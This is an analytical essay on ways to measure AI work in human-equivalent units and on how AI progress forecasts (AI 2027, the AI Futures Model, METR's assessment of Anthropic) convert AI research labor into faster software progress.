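Chip rental prices have swung widely. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* describes H100 rental prices falling from $8 an hour to $2 as a shortage turned into a glut. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of one-year contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If chip rental makes up $8,000 of the cost of a $10,000 NanoGPT run, doubling the rental price raises the total to $18,000 without making the trained model any faster.

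Better AI could make chips more expensive. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that an H100 able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the spot price. That is about $29 an hour if the chip runs around the clock.

A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that the chip wouldn't necessarily rent for $250,000, the value of the work it would do. If many companies rented out such chips, competition could keep the price far lower. Patel also expects that adding 10 million software engineers would reduce the value of each one.

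Still, if chips stay scarce, their price could rise towards the value of the work they do. AI would then cost nearly as much as people for the same result. A cost ratio near 1 could therefore mean that AI is barely worth using, or that it is so useful that companies have bid up the price of chips.

### The "AI Workload Unit"

Sharma, Bidollahkhani and Kunkel (2025), in *AI Work Quantization Model*, propose a unit that governments could use to tax AI. They write that one AI Workload Unit equals about 12 to 14 hours of human labor. To calculate a machine's score, they add up the speeds of its processors, memory and storage, put the total on a logarithmic scale and divide by the time the job takes:

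score = log(1 + total speed) ÷ log(1 + 10^18) ÷ running time in seconds

Sharma and colleagues' slowest example machine has a total speed of 45.5 and takes 600 seconds, which gives a score of 0.000154. The fastest has a total speed of 403.5 and takes 250 seconds, which gives a score of 0.000579. The researchers expected the same AI method to score similarly on different machines, but these two scores differ almost fourfold.

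Dividing by running time is the more basic problem. If a machine processes ten times as many documents and takes ten times as long, its score falls by 90%. A company could therefore reduce its tax by giving the machine more work.

The human data in the calibration comes from one person, who labeled 100 handwritten digits in 67 seconds, or 0.0186 hours. Sharma and colleagues don't show how they derived 12 to 14 hours from this time. If each machine's score represents those 67 seconds of work, one unit equals 121 hours on the slowest machine and 32 on the fastest. Even a consistent result would be weak evidence about other jobs, since it would rest on one person doing one very simple task.

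Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and colleagues define a measure much like net hours saved. That would be a much better basis for a unit, but the workload score doesn't use it.

### Salesforce's "Agentic Work Unit"

Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, introduced a commercial unit of AI work in February 2026. Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* defines it as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent". But the examples are smaller than what most people would call a task: a prompt processed, a reasoning chain completed or a tool invoked.

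Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The agent reads the message, works out what to do, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and issues the payment. Under this definition, that could be one unit or five. If a new model looks up every order twice, the count could rise even though the agent issues no more refunds. A refund sent to the wrong customer might also count.

The unit improves on tokens in one way, because it doesn't count each word when a model writes three pages of reasoning before issuing a refund. Salesforce says the number of tokens per unit isn't fixed and expects it to fall as its software improves.

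Outsiders can't check Salesforce's totals, and the company has revised them. It reported 2.4 billion units to date, including 771 million in the latest quarter. A quarter later, Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* gave a total of 3.8 billion. That is 1.4 billion more, but the same page puts the quarter's count at 1.6 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), Salesforce reported in December 7.2 billion units for the latest quarter, compared with 4 billion "on a restated basis" for an earlier period.

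Faisal (2026) notes in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* that Salesforce's results no longer gave separate revenue for Agentforce, the company's agent software. That revenue would have offered some evidence of what customers thought the work was worth, though it is harder to separate as Salesforce increasingly bundles agents with its other products.

Salesforce sensibly doesn't convert the units into human hours. If each of the 7.2 billion units replaced ten seconds of human work, the quarter's total would equal the work of about 38,000 full-time workers. At ten minutes each, it would equal the work of 2.3 million.

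### How the alternatives compare

| Measure | Unchanged if a new model does the same work? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it reflect useful output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per accepted result | No, it changes with prices and token use | Partly, since list prices are public but discounts and checking time usually aren't | Yes, if it includes failures and checking |
| Expenditure horizon | No, it also depends on what the new model charges | Yes, on a public problem with published runs | Partly, unless someone reviews the improvements |
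| AI Workload Unit | No, it changes with running time | The formula is public, but the conversion to human hours isn't | No |
| Agentic Work Unit | Only if the agent takes the same steps | No | Partly, since it counts steps whether or not they help |

Economists adjust for changing prices by valuing each year's output at the prices of one base year. An analyst could do the same for AI by valuing every accepted result at what a person would have charged for it in 2025. But that charge is the hours a person would have needed multiplied by a fixed wage, so the analyst would still have to estimate those hours.

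Cost is most useful alongside human hours. An insurer could report that its AI agents correctly settled 40,000 claims in a month, that each would have taken a person 30 minutes, and that each cost $2 in computing and $3 in staff time. If the price of computing doubled, the cost per claim would rise to $7, but the insurer would still report 20,000 human-equivalent hours.

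## How do forecasts turn numbers of AI researchers into faster progress?

An insurer can stop once it knows how many hours of human work its agents did. People who forecast AI progress have to go further, because they want to know how much sooner better AI will arrive if AI does the research. They usually take four steps:

1. The number of copies and their speed give an amount of research labor.
2. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so forecasters combine labor with the computing power available for experiments.
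3. Researchers with better judgment learn more from each experiment.
4. The resulting research effort improves AI software, though each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

The result is a *progress multiplier*. At 10×, AI software improves as much in one month as it would in ten months if people did all the research.

### AI 2027's multipliers

AI 2027 gives the number of AI copies, their speed and a progress multiplier for each quarter of 2027. These multipliers are quarterly averages, while the ones Newman criticized apply when AI reaches each milestone.

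| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Level of AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | Superhuman coder | 4× |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | Superhuman coder | 10× |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50× |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | Superintelligence | 2,000× |

From the first quarter to the fourth, the number of copies doubles and each copy becomes 1.9 times as fast. Effective labor grows 3.7-fold if each extra copy adds as much as the others, or 2.6-fold at a λ of 0.5, but the multiplier rises 500-fold. Nearly all of the multiplier's increase therefore has to come from better researchers. AI 2027 does expect the models to go from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human by the end of the year.

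An error in the number of copies therefore has little effect on the scenario's most dramatic prediction. At a λ of 0.5, a 20-fold increase in copies of the first-quarter model, from 300,000 to 6 million, would increase effective labor only 4.5-fold.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, presents a more detailed model. It first divides coding into many tasks. For each task, it adds human labor to AI labor, which is the computing power used on the task multiplied by the work AI does per unit of computing. A token exchange rate would enter at this step. The model then combines the tasks much as GATE does, so that a shortage of labor on a few of them holds back the rest, and raises the total to the power λ, about 0.5, to get L, the effective coding labor.

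The rate at which a company gets through experiments, X, depends on L and on C, the effective computing power for experiments:

X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on computing. As in GATE, a more negative ρ means the scarcer input limits the total more. When ρ is 1, labor and computing are interchangeable. The model's median estimate of ρ is −0.155, so extra labor can partly make up for a lack of chips. To get C, the model raises the number of chips to the power of 0.65, because extra chips have diminishing returns too.

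The last two steps are

research effort = X × T

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

T is *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7. S is software efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computation to train an equally capable AI model. β sets how quickly further progress becomes harder.

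Taste multiplies research effort directly, while two rounds of diminishing returns reduce the gain from extra coders. Suppose labor and computing have equal weight and both start at 1. If every researcher at a company went from median taste to the 99.9th percentile, research effort would rise 3.7-fold. Getting the same gain from coding labor alone would take about 370 times as many coders.

The model's first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Working alone, it must do as much as the human coders would without AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power. The milestone therefore depends on how much computing power the AI needs to match human coders. If an AI can do all the coding but needs ten times too many tokens to stay within the limit, it doesn't qualify until it can do the same work with a tenth of the computing power.

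The second milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers' taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. Only some of the model's numbers come from data, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

### Imagining a much faster workforce

No company has had hundreds of times as much research labor as its rivals, so forecasters have had to use thought experiments. Forethought asked AI researchers to imagine having 30 copies of each of their colleagues, all working at 30 times normal speed. Simply multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 900 workers per colleague.

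At a λ of 0.5, it is 164 times as much effective labor. If labor and computing again have equal weight, the formula for X gives a speed-up of about 8×, compared with only 4.4× for 900 copies at normal speed. Forethought assumes an initial speed-up of between 2× and 32× in its own forecasts.

The researchers were guessing about something none of them had experienced. But they do know which of their projects are held up by a shortage of chips and which by a shortage of people, and much of the formula is meant to capture that.

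Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approached the question from the opposite direction in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). They imagined three companies that use the same total amount of computing:

- An ordinary company has 4,000 researchers and a year to work.
- A slow company has 800 researchers and only a week, with enough extra chips to use a year's worth of computing in that time.
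- An automated company has 200,000 researchers who work 50 times as fast as people.

Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less than the ordinary one. If losing labor slows progress that much, adding labor should speed it up a lot, unless today's companies happen to be right at the point where more labor stops helping. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the automated company's speed-up at about 20×.

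The formula for X shows the extent to which this argument holds. The table uses equal weights and a λ of 0.5, and omits differences in research taste.

| ρ | Slow company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|
| −0.155 | 17 times slower | 10 times faster |
| −1 | 59 times slower | 2 times faster |

With the AI Futures Model's value of ρ, the automated company gets halfway to 20×, and better research taste could make up the rest. But at a ρ of −1, the slow company does even worse and the automated one barely gains. Someone can therefore agree that the slow company would fail and still doubt that the automated one would progress much faster. The argument works well against people who think labor hardly matters, but it can't be used to tell how quickly extra labor stops helping.

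### Counting ability as extra copies

New models are usually more capable as well as cheaper to run, so a forecaster who counts workers has to account for the added capability. In their study for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden convert it into extra parallel workers.

The size of the conversion depends on λ. If a better model doubles the effective labor of the same number of copies, the improvement is worth

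2^(1/λ)

times as many of the old copies. That is 2 at a λ of 1, 3.2 at Forethought's 0.6 and 4 at 0.5. A company running a million copies of the new model could therefore claim 2 million, 3.2 million or 4 million workers by the old standard. The less useful extra copies are, the more of them it takes to match a better model, so a pessimistic view of parallel work produces the largest headcount.

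*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. This criticism seems right for large improvements. Converting improvements into parallel workers assumes that enough copies of a weaker researcher can always match a stronger one, but copies that share a blind spot may all choose the wrong experiment. The conversion is a reasonable shortcut for small improvements, and it lets Davidson and Houlden describe progress with a single number.

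### What happens to a tenfold error?

Published exchange rates differ by far more than a factor of ten. Suppose a forecaster counts a million tokens as an hour of human coding, but the true figure is 100,000. The company then has ten times as much AI labor as the forecaster thinks. If AI does all the coding, and labor and computing have equal weight and both start at 1, the error shrinks at each step:

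| Step | Calculation | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 | 10× |
| Effective labor | 10^0.5 | 3.2× |
| Experiment throughput | ((1 + 3.2^−0.155) ÷ 2)^(1 ÷ −0.155) | 1.7× |

Research effort is also 1.7 times as high, so at first software improves 1.7 times as fast. That advantage fades as the company uses up the easier ideas sooner. If research effort doubles every year anyway, a permanent 1.7-fold increase eventually puts the company about nine and a half months ahead of where it would have been, but no further. The model behind AI 2027 left out this fading, which implied that if AI doubled the rate of progress once, progress would stay twice as fast forever.

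The error matters even less while AI can do only part of the work. Suppose AI does half of the coding tasks, people do the other half, and each task starts with the same amount of labor. Ten times as much AI labor then raises total coding labor only 1.4-fold, because the tasks people do limit the total. Experiment throughput rises by 9%.

Other assumptions make the error more important. The table shows how much a tenfold error changes experiment throughput once AI does all the coding.

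| How easily labor replaces computing | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (ρ = −1) | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| AI Futures Model (ρ = −0.155) | 1.7× | 2.9× |
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 2.1× | 5.5× |

If each extra copy adds as much as the last and labor can fully replace chips, more than half of the error remains. The gain from extra copies also depends on how much labor a company already has. At a λ of 0.5 and the AI Futures Model's ρ, a company with 100 times the baseline's effective labor would gain only 1.4× from another tenfold increase in copies.

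Feedback can make the error much more serious. Better software lets the same chips run more copies and can also give each copy better research taste. If research effort therefore grows in proportion to S^m, the outcome depends on whether m is greater than β. When m is less than β, ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, and growth slows unless the company adds chips or people. When m is greater than β, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before.

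In the second case, the time until progress becomes explosive is inversely proportional to research effort at the start. If a forecaster expects explosive progress in four years, but research effort is really 1.7 times as high throughout, it will arrive in about two years and four months. That is about 20 months sooner than forecast, whereas the same error in the earlier example could bring the forecast forward by at most nine and a half months.

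With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Model gives a 38% chance that improvements in taste alone would be enough for this kind of acceleration. In the median case they wouldn't be enough, and each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. The model also predicts that extra coding labor will matter less as chips for experiments run short, which limits how much even this feedback can magnify an error in the headcount.

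### Do AI researchers use up the chips for experiments?

A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment, so AI 2027's leading company uses only 6% of its computing power to run researchers. That is about 400,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, compared with 980,000 for experiments, and about 1 million in the fourth quarter, compared with more than 5 million. But a very large number of AI researchers share the computing power for experiments. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI used an average of 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024, or about ten per employee if it had 1,000 staff. In early 2027, there are only 3.3 H100-equivalents for each AI copy, which thinks about 20 times as fast as a person. Each hour of human-speed thinking is therefore matched by about a sixtieth as much computing for experiments as in 2024.

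The formula for X shows why a company might not want more researchers. Suppose AI 2027's company doubles its AI workforce in the last quarter by moving another 6% of its computing power from experiments to running researchers, which leaves 29% for experiments instead of 35%. With equal weights, the effect depends on how much labor the company already has:

| Effective labor before the move, relative to computing | Change in experiment throughput |
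|---|---|
| 1 | +11% |
| 100 | +3% |
| 1,000 | −1% |

The first AI researchers are well worth their chips, but after a while more of them would slow research down.

How strongly experiments limit progress is very uncertain. With equal weights, unlimited coding labor could raise throughput at most about 87-fold without more computing. The AI Futures Project's 90% range for the rate of progress with unlimited coding labor is 2 to about 200 times the present rate. If the true limit is twice the present rate, almost any large number of AI coders will give the same forecast.

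One reply is that companies with abundant labor will change their research, perhaps favoring questions that take a lot of thought and little computing. AI might also learn to run each experiment with less computing. Lifland expects these changes, which the model leaves out, to make progress somewhat faster than it predicts. The reply is plausible for work such as making chip code faster, where a test can take seconds. It is weaker for ideas about training, because a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large one.

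### How the forecasts changed

The AI Futures Model's central forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2031, almost five years later than the forecast from a comparable version of AI 2027's model. About two of those years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Including computing for experiments added about a year, and slower growth in chips and staff added about another. The rest came from updated estimates of other inputs, which did not include the number of AI copies.

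The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of AI 2027's authors, moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They did so mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tested how much the result depended on the AI Futures Model's details. It used a model with fewer parts and deliberately conservative assumptions, and its central forecast was that AI would do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

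By August, the forecasters had found a method that avoids counting workers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and U the uplift an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2× today, 20× for an automated coder and a doubling time of 5 months:

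5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

This is easier to check than a headcount, since researchers can at least try to measure uplift. But today's uplift is also disputed. Kokotajlo treats 1.04×, from METR's second developer trial, as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4×. With the other two numbers unchanged, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030 if uplift is 1.04× and in September 2027 if it is 4×.

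The AI Futures Project got similar dates from this method, from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. It also compared events with its 2025 scenario and found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

### What has happened at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, although AI is automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

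In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

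The two accounts could both be true. AI could help with many steps while the slowest steps still set the overall pace, and things may have changed since the October report. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. For now, the October report is better evidence on the overall pace, because its finding covers the whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't include a rate.

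Outside investigators from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and they tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4× when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

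In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8. This speedup came five months earlier than in AI 2027's scenario. Under their own model, the chance of reaching it by November 2026 had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. When they kept only the model's simulations that reached 1.7× by November, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

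This is a large change to base mainly on one report. When a result is so unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong or the measurement may be too high, and METR's range is consistent with both. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the finding consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying.

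The role of experiments is also in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but that leaves the chips researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more of those chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

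software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing for experiments^0.45

If labor and computing both double, progress doubles, but the extra labor alone would have raised it only 1.46-fold. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so data on its actual use of experiment chips would be a better test. If Anthropic bought or reassigned the chips because of AI's help, AI also deserves some indirect credit for what they added.

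Even an exact figure for the acceleration is consistent with very different numbers of human-equivalent workers, depending on the formula and its assumptions. Suppose AI made progress 1.7 times as fast at a company with 1,000 researchers and a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Greenblatt's formula implies 2.6 times as much labor, which is 1,600 extra workers if copies lose no efficiency by working in parallel. Under the same assumption, the AI Futures Model's formula with equal weights implies about 2,000. With a λ of 0.5, which assumes that parallel work is less efficient, it implies about 8,000.
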